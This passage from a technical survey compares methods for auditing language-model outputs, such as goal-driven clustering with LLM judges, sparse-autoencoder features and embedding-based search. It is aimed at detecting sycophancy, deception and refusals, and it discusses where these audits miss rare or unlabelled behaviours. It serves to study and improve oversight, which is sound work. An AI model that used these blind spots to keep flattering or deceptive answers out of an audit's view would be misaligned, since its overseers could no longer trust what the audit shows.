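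On five topic datasets, this method had an average F1 of 0.64, compared with 0.62 for the method of Wang and colleagues and 0.65 for k-means on embeddings, which produces no descriptions. Simply asking a language model for descriptions scored 0.27. When the researchers replaced the embeddings with vectors that contain no information about similarity, this method's score fell to 0.50. This dependence on embeddings is a drawback for an audit, because if flattery barely affects the vectors, sorting texts by them won't show the proposer what flattering answers have in common.

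*ClusterFusion* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses embeddings only to choose and order the texts that the language model reads. GPT-4o writes exactly K topics with definitions, then assigns each text to one of them. ClusterFusion put 53.8% of 406 YouTube comments about OpenAI's Codex, a coding tool, in the right group, compared with 44.5% for the best embedding-based method.

In the newest method, Löwe and Silcock's *Agentic Clustering* (2026), six or seven models propose groups from different samples and another merges the proposals. An "auditor" then tests the groups on unseen texts and labels a text "none" if no group fits. A coordinating model can merge, split or add groups. Claude Opus 4.7 does this work on samples, and the cheaper GPT-5-mini labels the full collection.

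Löwe and Silcock report that their method's average adjusted Rand index was 47% higher than that of the best earlier method they tested. This index measures agreement between two groupings, corrected for chance. Their seven datasets cover customer requests, topics and emotions. They didn't test Wang and colleagues' method. In two datasets, 18% and 35% of the texts belong to no group. Keeping these texts favors a method that can label a text "none" over k-means, which assigns every text to a group.

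*Evalet* (2025) applies a similar idea to fragments of language-model responses. An evaluator selects fragments related to a stated criterion, and a language model names groups of them in terms of that criterion. Working with fragments could help detect a single flattering sentence that would otherwise be missed in a long answer.

### Recovering known failure patterns

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori et al., December 2025) tested whether prompting or embeddings can better identify where a model fails. The study used exam questions labeled by subject and school math problems labeled by skill. A subject or skill counted as a known failure pattern if at least a third of the model's answers were wrong.

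They compared four methods. The simplest gave GPT-4o all the questions a model had answered wrong and asked what they had in common. D5 compared these questions with the ones the model had answered correctly. The other two, IntegrAI and Mapper Graphs, grouped questions by their embeddings and had a language model describe the groups. A judge then rated how well the closest description matched each known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match).

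| Questions and model tested | Known patterns | Simple prompt | D5 | IntegrAI | Mapper Graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School math, GPT-4o | 1 | 3.00 | 2.67 | 3.00 | Not reported |
| School math, GPT-3.5 | 5 | 3.67 | 2.40 | 3.13 | 3.00 |
| School math, Claude 3 Sonnet | 7 | 2.86 | 3.29 | 3.00 | 3.62 |
| School math, Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 3.00 | 3.67 |
| School math, Claude 3 Haiku | 7 | 3.66 | 3.43 | 3.05 | 3.00 |
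| Exam math, GPT-3.5 | 5 | 4.47 | 2.93 | 2.40 | 4.53 |
| Exam health, GPT-3.5 | 2 | 3.50 | 2.83 | 2.67 | 1.67 |

Across the six rows with complete results, the simple prompt averages about 3.7, Mapper Graphs 3.2, D5 3.0 and IntegrAI 2.9. According to Stringham and colleagues, a description rated 4 is usually detailed enough to be useful, while one rated 3 often omits something important. Most of the scores are therefore too low for the descriptions to be relied on, and no method scores highest in every row.

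The highest scores were on exam math, where GPT-3.5 did so badly that all five subjects counted as failure patterns. A method could therefore score well just by listing the subjects. The scores measure only whether a method finds the known patterns and don't penalize it for reporting false ones.

The patterns are subjects and skills, which should suit embeddings better than behaviors do, but the embedding methods had no consistent advantage. The study doesn't show which approach would be better at finding flattery, but it gives little reason to expect that embeddings would be.

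### The cost of judging every pair

If the judge checks 10,000 outputs against 30 candidate descriptions separately, it makes 300,000 judgments, while an embedder needs 10,000 runs. If each output has 400 tokens and each description has 20, the judge processes 126 million tokens and the embedder processes 4 million. The judge also has to start again when the analyst changes the goal.

Putting all 30 descriptions in one prompt reduces the work to 10,000 calls and about 10 million tokens. Xu and colleagues, and Löwe and Silcock, use one call per text, but they request only one label, so an answer that flatters the user and omits a warning will appear in only one group. An auditor could request every label that applies.

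Another option is to choose the descriptions using a sample of the outputs. Checking 1,000 outputs against 30 candidate descriptions takes 30,000 calls to the language model, and sorting all 10,000 outputs into the chosen groups takes another 10,000. The total is 40,000 calls instead of 300,000, but a rare behavior may be missing from the sample.

If the behavior can be detected from the embeddings, the analyst can save more by training a probe on the judge's labels for the sample, much as GSTransform does.

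### When the judge is wrong

Wang and colleagues tested their judge, a small model called Flan-T5, by giving it the correct descriptions of the 14 groups in DBpedia. It almost never accepted a text that didn't belong to a group, but it often rejected texts that did. It accepted 99% of the entries about athletes, 44% of those about companies and 26% of those about artists, and the average across all groups was 61%. The instruction to answer "no" when uncertain may have contributed to the wrong rejections.

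GPT-4o did better in the tests by Xu and colleagues than in the study by Cheng and colleagues. Given the correct topics, it put 80% to 92% of texts in the right group, depending on the dataset. But choosing the best topic from a list is easier than recognizing implicit endorsement, which GPT-4o struggled with in the Cheng study.

Even a good judge can produce a misleading group when the behavior is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are sycophantic, and the judge flags 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The group will contain 90 sycophantic answers and 198 others, so only 31% of it will be sycophantic. An analyst who looks only at the group's name and size would conclude that the behavior is almost three times as common as it is.

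A judge can also overestimate differences between collections. The D5 researchers paid crowdworkers to check a hand-picked set of discoveries, and the judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with theirs. In all five examples the paper discusses in detail, the judge gave a larger difference than people did. For example, the judge scored the difference between two airlines' reviews on "mentions lack of legroom" at 0.38, while people scored it at 0.16.

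The judge's scores came from the same texts that the system had used to find the descriptions, which may explain part of the gap. The judge's result for legroom had a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could still come from a judge that makes the same mistake thousands of times.

### Sensitivity to the prompt and the sample

Wang and colleagues rewrote the prompts for the proposer and the judge and concluded that the method isn't sensitive to wording. The results mostly support this, since most scores changed by three points or less. With the new judge prompt, however, the score on DBpedia fell from 71 to 63 and the score for news locations rose from 76 to 82.

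The choice of texts for the proposer matters more. The score for New York Times topics was 70 after five rounds and 48 after one.

Xu and colleagues found that even the order of the texts affects accuracy. On 2,472 tweets, GPT-4o was 71.6% accurate when it read them in random order and 87.1% accurate when embeddings were used to place similar tweets near each other. The second figure had a standard deviation of 8.6 points over five runs, so a single run could be much less accurate. Given the correct topics, GPT-4o reached 92.1%. Most of the errors with random order therefore seem to come from proposing the wrong topics rather than from misassigning tweets.

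Rare behaviors are harder to find. Suppose one output in 1,000 is deceptive, and the proposer reads four samples of 50 outputs. The chance that those 200 outputs include a deceptive one is about 18%, and a single example may not be enough to prompt a description.

Even if the model proposes the right description, the selection stage may discard it. A description that fits 10 of 10,000 outputs can lower the total penalty by at most 10, while one that fits 300 otherwise uncovered outputs lowers it by 300. With K fixed, selection favors the second description. An auditor should therefore read the rejected candidates too.

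Wang and colleagues tested unequal groups, but they reduced the smallest only to a quarter of their original size. Their method's score fell by 8 to 12 points, about as much as INSTRUCTOR's. This test gives little evidence of how well the method would find a behavior that occurs in one output in 1,000.

Sending texts that no description covers back to the proposer helps only if the rare outputs are among them. A deceptive answer may already fit "gives direct advice," so it won't be sent back. The auditor in *Agentic Clustering* has the same problem because it looks for texts that fit no group. The system can also finish when 85% of the texts it checks fit a group, so a rare behavior could remain among the other 15%.

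Xu and colleagues try to protect small groups by clustering the embeddings and sampling equally from each cluster. This should help with rare topics, but a rare behavior that occurs across many topics won't have its own cluster. Four of their five datasets were small enough for GPT-4o to read in full, so the results provide little evidence about the sampling method.

### When the goal assumes the answer

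Suppose an analyst asks a model to group answers by how they flatter the user. The proposer has to return descriptions, so it will probably list kinds of flattery even if none of the answers contain any. The judge should reject those descriptions, but a judge that wrongly accepts 2% of texts would still put about 200 of 10,000 answers in a "flatters the user" group.

A more specific goal can improve accuracy for a similar reason. On the comments about Codex, accuracy rose from 53.8% to 66.0% after Xu and colleagues supplied background information and told GPT-4o to put remarks about the presenters in one group, which was also a group in the human labels. The prompt therefore revealed part of the answer, although the researchers point out that they never listed all the groups. The background information probably helped too.

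A broad goal such as "how the answer treats the user" doesn't name flattery, so it leaves room for descriptions such as "corrects the user," "talks down to the user" and "praises a bad plan." But a goal can be so broad that the most obvious difference dominates the descriptions. D5's accuracy with GPT-4 and the judge fell from 27% to 15% when the goal was only to understand how two collections differ. In a separate test of realistic problems with an older model, the researchers rated 79% of the proposed descriptions as relevant when the prompt included the goal and 52% when it didn't.

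The goal "how the answer treats the user" is more specific than that. It names a kind of property without listing its possible values, and goals of this type sometimes work. In the 2024 paper, Zhong and colleagues asked for math problems to be grouped by the skills they require, and the system recovered all five labeled areas, including geometry and number theory. Wang and colleagues also got good results with goals about location and language, but not with a goal about style. The successful goals all have familiar categories, but there is no standard list of ways to treat a user.

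A broad goal still limits what the analyst can find. A polite answer that gives the wrong dose may end up under "gives clear instructions," because the error isn't about how the answer treats the user. Even sycophancy could be hard to isolate if the model groups answers by warmth, because an impersonal answer can also take the user's side.

The analyst can check how much the goal determines the result by clustering two collections of answers on the same topics, one with known sycophantic answers and one in which people checked for them and found none. If a "flatters the user" group of about the same size appears in both, the goal or the judge is producing it. If the group appears only in the first collection, the analyst can check whether it contains the known sycophantic answers.

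## Embeddings whose dimensions are named features

A single number in an ordinary embedding has no meaning that a person can look up. If each number recorded a named property instead, such as "declines a request" or "mentions taxes," an analyst could keep the numbers about behavior and delete the rest. Goal-driven clustering also produces named properties, but a language model has to check them against the texts. Jiang and colleagues use a tool from research on the internals of language models to get tens of thousands of named properties from one pass over each text.

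### From hidden states to labels

The method starts with a reader model, a language model that processes a text without having to answer it. Jiang and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B and recorded its hidden state at every token, at layer 50. A sparse autoencoder then rewrites each hidden state x as a much longer list of numbers, a, in which nearly every number is zero:

a = σ(Wx + b)

x̂ = W′a + b′

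The function σ sets weak values to zero, and x̂ approximates the hidden state x using the values that remain. Training adjusts the weights W, W′, b and b′ to keep x̂ close to x while few numbers in a are nonzero. As a result, each number tends to respond to one recognizable concept, which researchers call a feature.

The features have no names at first. A language model labels each feature by reading ten phrases that activate it and ten that don't, then describing what sets the first ten apart. Jiang and colleagues used a ready-made autoencoder with 65,536 features from Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally. Goodfire had trained it on chatbot conversations.

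The last step turns many tokens into one vector by keeping each feature's highest value in the text. This avoids the dilution that averaging causes, because the text after a short refusal can't lower a refusal feature's maximum.

Taking a feature's maximum activation across tokens makes false alarms more likely in longer texts, because each token is another chance for one. If each token has an independent 0.1% chance of activating the feature by mistake, at least one mistaken activation occurs in 2% of 20-token texts and 33% of 400-token texts. A refusal spoken by a character in a story could also activate a refusal feature as strongly as a real refusal.

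One reader model can process text from any other model. However, the features describe the reader model's states, not those of the model that wrote the text, so they can't distinguish a lie from an honest mistake with the same wording.

### Choosing which features count

For clustering, Jiang and colleagues record only whether each feature is active in a text. They compare two texts by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of features active in both texts divided by the number active in at least one. The three invented answers below have four active features each.

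| Invented answer | Active features |
|---|---|
| Flattering answer about a cold | medicine, illness, dosage, praise |
| Plain answer about a cold | medicine, illness, dosage, correction |
| Flattering answer about taxes | taxes, income, deductions, praise |

The two answers about colds share three of five features, so their similarity is 0.6. The two flattering answers share one of seven, for a similarity of 0.14. If the analyst keeps only "praise" and "correction," the first similarity falls to 0 and the second rises to 1. The answers now group by behavior, although the texts and their features haven't changed.

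To choose the features, the analyst writes a phrase such as "praising the user." An ordinary embedder compares the phrase with the feature labels, and the analyst keeps the features whose labels are most similar. Spectral clustering then treats the texts as a network linked by similarity and divides it where the links are weak. Filtering can therefore make a behavior the main basis for grouping texts without labeled outputs, as long as the autoencoder has learned suitable features and their labels are accurate.

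### Clustering by something other than topic

Jiang and colleagues first tested this on 960 synthetic news paragraphs that varied in topic, sentiment, time frame (past, present or future) and style (factual or narrative). For each property, a language model suggested search phrases, and the researchers kept the 100 features closest to each phrase. The filtered features recovered every grouping more precisely than ordinary embeddings or Instructor-Large, an embedder that takes instructions. Both tended to group the paragraphs by topic.

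A language model had written the paragraphs to fit the categories, which probably made the differences clearer than they would be in ordinary writing. The search phrases could also name the categories, such as "positive" and "negative" for sentiment. On real tweets labeled by sentiment or emotion, neither the embeddings nor the features matched the labels well, and the researchers couldn't find search phrases that fixed this. They suggest that an autoencoder with many features for sadness and few for surprise may separate kinds of sadness before it separates sadness from surprise.

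Their next test used 1,000 solutions to school math problems, which had no correct grouping to recover. They prompted Instructor-Large to represent each text by its "step by step reasoning style," and kept the 500 features with labels closest to "step by step reasoning." A language model then described each cluster. To check the descriptions, a judge used only them to assign every solution to a cluster. The last column gives the share of each cluster's solutions that the judge assigned to that same cluster.

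| Method | What the three clusters have in common | Solutions put back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary embedding | Time and speed; money; counting objects | 42%, 94%, 98% |
| Instructor-Large | Time; money; counting objects | 52%, 98%, 88% |
| Filtered features | "First" and "then"; "so" and "since"; direct calculation | 75%, 55%, 73% |

The filtered features grouped solutions by how they present the reasoning, while the other two methods grouped them by what the problem is about. An auditor would want this kind of change, but the clusters partly reflect which connecting words the solutions use. Counting "first," "then," "so" and "since" might produce similar groups, and Jiang and colleagues didn't try a lexical baseline here.

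Instructor-Large is also an old baseline, from 2022. Newer instruction-trained embedders follow some instructions far better, so its failure doesn't rule out producing these groups with an instruction.

Results on movie descriptions were weaker. Without a filter, the features grouped the descriptions by a trivial property, their opening words (such as "A" or "The story of"), instead of mainly by genre. When the researchers filtered for how the characters are described, the judge put an average of only 40% of descriptions back in their clusters, compared with 64% for Instructor-Large, which still grouped by genre. Random assignment to the five clusters would give 20%, and one of the filtered clusters scored 17%.

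### Searching for texts that have a property

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether named features help with searches for a property, such as "the model expresses empathy," rather than a subject. They built a benchmark from six collections of 10,000 texts each and wrote 30 to 50 queries for each collection. A language model judged which texts matched each query.

The method finds features whose labels resemble the query, has a language model discard some of them and rank the rest, and scores each text by a weighted sum of the remaining features' values. The baselines included keyword search and embedding models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The strongest baseline had a language model write phrases that a matching text might contain, then searched for them with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large.

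The researchers scored each ranking by average precision. At each matching text in the ranking, they calculated the fraction of texts up to and including that one that matched, then averaged these fractions. If the only two matching texts are at ranks 1 and 4, the fractions are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. The table gives the mean over all queries.

| Collection | OpenAI with example phrases | Features | Both combined |
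|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot prompts | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Chatbot responses | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Reasoning traces | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Mixed documents (the Pile) | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Biology abstracts | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Short stories | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

Features alone score slightly higher on average, 0.44 to 0.42. Combining the two rankings raises the average to 0.49, which suggests that the two methods find different texts. The researchers tuned both methods on the benchmark itself, so all these scores may be somewhat too high.

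The clearest example is a search for responses from a model stuck in a repetitive loop. Searching with the query alone, using OpenAI's embedder, returned a text about a model's memory getting corrupted as the top result. Searching with example phrases such as "The sky is blue. The sky is blue" returned "Grass is green." Searching with features returned French text repeating "de la peur" and a recipe that repeatedly listed the same ingredients. Average precision on this query was 0.53 with features and 0.13 with example phrases.

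Features can cause the same confusion between having a property and mentioning it. In a search for brief responses, the closest feature was "Instructions requesting brief or concise responses," which describes what a user asks for. Average precision fell from 0.66 with example phrases to 0.43 with features.

Jiang and colleagues mention property search as a possible way to find sycophancy, but they report no score for a sycophancy query. A feature for praise could find flattering words, but it would have trouble distinguishing flattery from deserved compliments. The reader model could instead process the user's message before the answer, with only the features from the answer's tokens kept. The model's states at those tokens can draw on the message, but whether any feature then represents unwarranted agreement is an open question.

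### Comparing answers to the same prompts

With named features, an auditor can also compare two models without clustering. If both answer the same prompts, their outputs cover roughly the same topics, so features that are much more frequent in one model's outputs often concern how that model responds. To test this, Jiang and colleagues had one model answer the same questions in different tones, including sarcastic and antagonistic ones. A judge compared the intended tone with the five features that differed most, scoring 1 for a match and 0.5 for a related description, and the average score was 0.8.

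They then compared Grok-4 with nine other models on 1,000 chat prompts. Based on the features, Grok-4 appeared to clarify ambiguous questions more often than the others, and a judge that read the responses found a difference of 20 percentage points. This approach used one-eighth to one-half as many tokens as having a language model propose the differences, partly because the feature vectors are reusable.

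The judge's check matters because the method compares so many features. The autoencoder came with 61,521 labels, so testing each feature at the usual 5% level would produce about 3,000 false differences even if the two models behaved identically. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), which applies sparse autoencoders to social science, calls the analysis by Jiang and colleagues purely descriptive.

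### Missing features and wrong labels

Goodfire's autoencoder has about 4,000 fewer labels than features. Jiang and colleagues suggest this may be because Goodfire removed "a significant portion of harmful features" before release. Removing them makes sense for a company whose customers can use features to change a model's behavior, but it is a serious problem for an audit. If the features for threats or manipulation are gone, an analyst can't filter or search by them. A comparison of two models would still list differences, with no sign that the most important one was missing.

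The search results are consistent with such gaps but don't prove them. On mixed documents, average precision for sexually explicit text was 0.06 with features and 0.44 with example phrases. For angry or hostile language, it was 0.18 with features and 0.46 with example phrases. However, the autoencoder had a feature labeled "Sexually explicit erotic narrative passages," so missing features can't be the whole explanation.

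A feature can also be missing because the autoencoder never learned it. The researchers planted ten Croatian texts full of emojis among 990 other documents and looked for features that occurred together. Goodfire's autoencoder revealed the link between Croatian and emojis. Another autoencoder, which had about 16,000 features and was trained on a much smaller reader model, missed it, and none of its labels contained the word "Croatian" or "Slavic." Search also worked best on chatbot text and other material similar to the autoencoder's training data. An auditor studying long records of agents' actions might need a different autoencoder, and Goodfire's service accepted only 2,048 tokens at a time.

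A feature with an accurate label can still miss some of the texts an analyst expects it to cover. One cause is feature absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive when a more specific one takes its place. For example, "declines a request" might respond to most refusals but not to refusals about weapons, which have their own feature. An analyst who kept only the general feature would then miss the refusals that matter most. The analyst could find some of these gaps by adding known examples of a behavior to the collection and checking which features respond.

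Another limit is that running a 70-billion-parameter reader takes far more computation than running an ordinary embedder, though less than asking a language model about thousands of properties one at a time.

### Vectors made of yes-or-no answers

An analyst who already knows which properties matter can name the dimensions before computing the embedding. Benara and colleagues (2024) do this in *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, where each number in the vector is a language model's answer to a yes-or-no question about the text.

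An audit might use the questions "Does the answer decline the request?", "Does it praise the user?" and "Does it leave out part of the question?" With 1 for yes and 0 for no, a bare refusal would be (1, 0, 1) and a flattering answer that covers everything would be (0, 1, 0), whether the topic is colds or taxes. Topic affects the vectors only if a question is about it or the model's mistakes depend on it.

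This means nobody has to guess the labels afterward, and the model can read the user's message before it answers. But it has the same errors and costs as the judge in goal-driven clustering, and unlike a sparse autoencoder, it can't reveal a property that nobody thought to ask about.

### Features from differences between ordinary embeddings

Goodfire trained its autoencoder on a language model's hidden states, so good results with its features don't show whether ordinary embeddings contain the same properties. Other researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary embeddings. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) does this to explain search results, and *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) does it to study why people prefer one chatbot answer to another.

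They work with preference data, in which a person sees two answers to a prompt and picks the better one. Their method has three steps:

1. Embed both answers with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, subtract one vector from the other, and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. It has 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair.
2. Have a language model describe each feature after reading five pairs with high values. Keep the description only if it predicts the feature's values on other pairs significantly better than chance.
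3. Use a regression to estimate how each feature affects the chance that people choose an answer, after accounting for length.

Subtraction removes much of the topic, as it did when Freire and colleagues compared pleasant and unpleasant scenarios. Several of the remaining features describe refusals or evasive answers.

| Dataset | Feature | Share of pairs | Change in chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
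| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | 16% | −31 points |
| LMArena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | 22% | −21 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | 23% | −14 points |
| PRISM | Won't give opinions on controversial topics | 20% | −14 points |

This is direct evidence that ordinary embeddings contain information about refusal and open evasion. Much like a linear probe, the autoencoder computes each feature from a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding difference, but it learned these features without labels. On HH-RLHF, Movva and colleagues got similar features from a different embedder, including one for refusing harmful requests.

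A second experiment suggests that the strongest values of the refusal feature are reliable. People on LMArena often preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal, so Movva and colleagues reversed people's choices in the 1,000 pairs with the highest values. They trained a reward model, which predicts human preferences, on the corrected data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%), and its other scores hardly changed, so many of the reversed pairs must have contrasted a refusal with an unsafe answer. The experiment doesn't show how many weaker or unusual refusals the feature missed.

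The features are much less reliable as a group. The average correlation between a feature's values and a judge's use of its description was 0.33, and only about 20 of the 32 features passed the test in a typical dataset. PCA did much worse, averaging a correlation of 0.13 and about five passing features. An auditor who subtracts paired answers may therefore need more than PCA to get directions a person can interpret.

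HypotheSAEs, an earlier method from some of the same researchers, starts from a label instead of pairs. It trains an autoencoder on ordinary text embeddings, selects the features that best predict the label, and has a language model describe each feature by comparing texts where its value is high with texts where it is zero (*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, 2026). *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) reports that HypotheSAEs produced better hypotheses than raw embedding dimensions, topic models or prompting a language model. The paper argues for using autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, and accepts that many other methods work for known ones.

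Given a judge's sycophancy labels, HypotheSAEs might find that sycophantic answers tend to open with an apology. It might equally find that they are longer or that they come from medical conversations, so the data would need topic-matched pairs.

### What ordinary embeddings leave out

In the math solutions, manner of reasoning has a detectable effect on the distances between ordinary embeddings, but it affects them much less than content does. Jiang and colleagues measured how tightly each cluster holds together in the ordinary embedding space, compared with random groups of solutions. The clusters by content were 16 to 46 standard deviations tighter than random, and those by manner of reasoning were only 2 to 4 standard deviations tighter.

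Results can be much better for a behavior with standard wording. When the researchers used ordinary embeddings to divide chatbot responses into 50 clusters, one cluster contained responses in which the assistant expressed confusion and asked for clarification. The judge assigned 98.7% of these responses back to that cluster. Like the cluster of bare refusals that Archiwaranguprok and colleagues found, it probably depends heavily on repeated phrases.

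Jiang and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict from a response's ordinary embedding whether each feature was active in the response. Some features were much easier to predict than others that were equally common. Mentions of musicians and discussions of energy sources were among the easiest, while references to web addresses and to an AI model's knowledge cutoff were among the hardest. Conditional statements were also easy to predict, so topic doesn't fully explain the differences. They tentatively conclude that embeddings tend to lose very specific and very generic features.

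Correctness may be harder to recover from embeddings. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, partly because they thought embeddings were unlikely to encode correctness. They didn't test this assumption, which matters for safety because sycophantic and deceptive answers often differ from good ones mainly in whether they are right.

The hidden states of a language model may contain more of this information. *SparseRM* (2025) selects features from a chat model's hidden states that distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones. On a test of truthfulness, it links four of the top ten features to judging whether a statement is correct. One of the four is labeled "WRONG, untrue remarks," but another is labeled "Concluding or summarizing statements," which has no obvious connection to truth. Even the "untrue remarks" feature could respond to text that calls something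 wrong rather than text that is wrong, just as a search for looping text can return text about loops.

Researchers could use the classifiers that Jiang and colleagues trained to test the four behaviors more directly. They could pick the features labeled as refusal, praise or agreement, check those labels against a judge, and measure how well an ordinary embedding predicts each feature on topics not in the training data.
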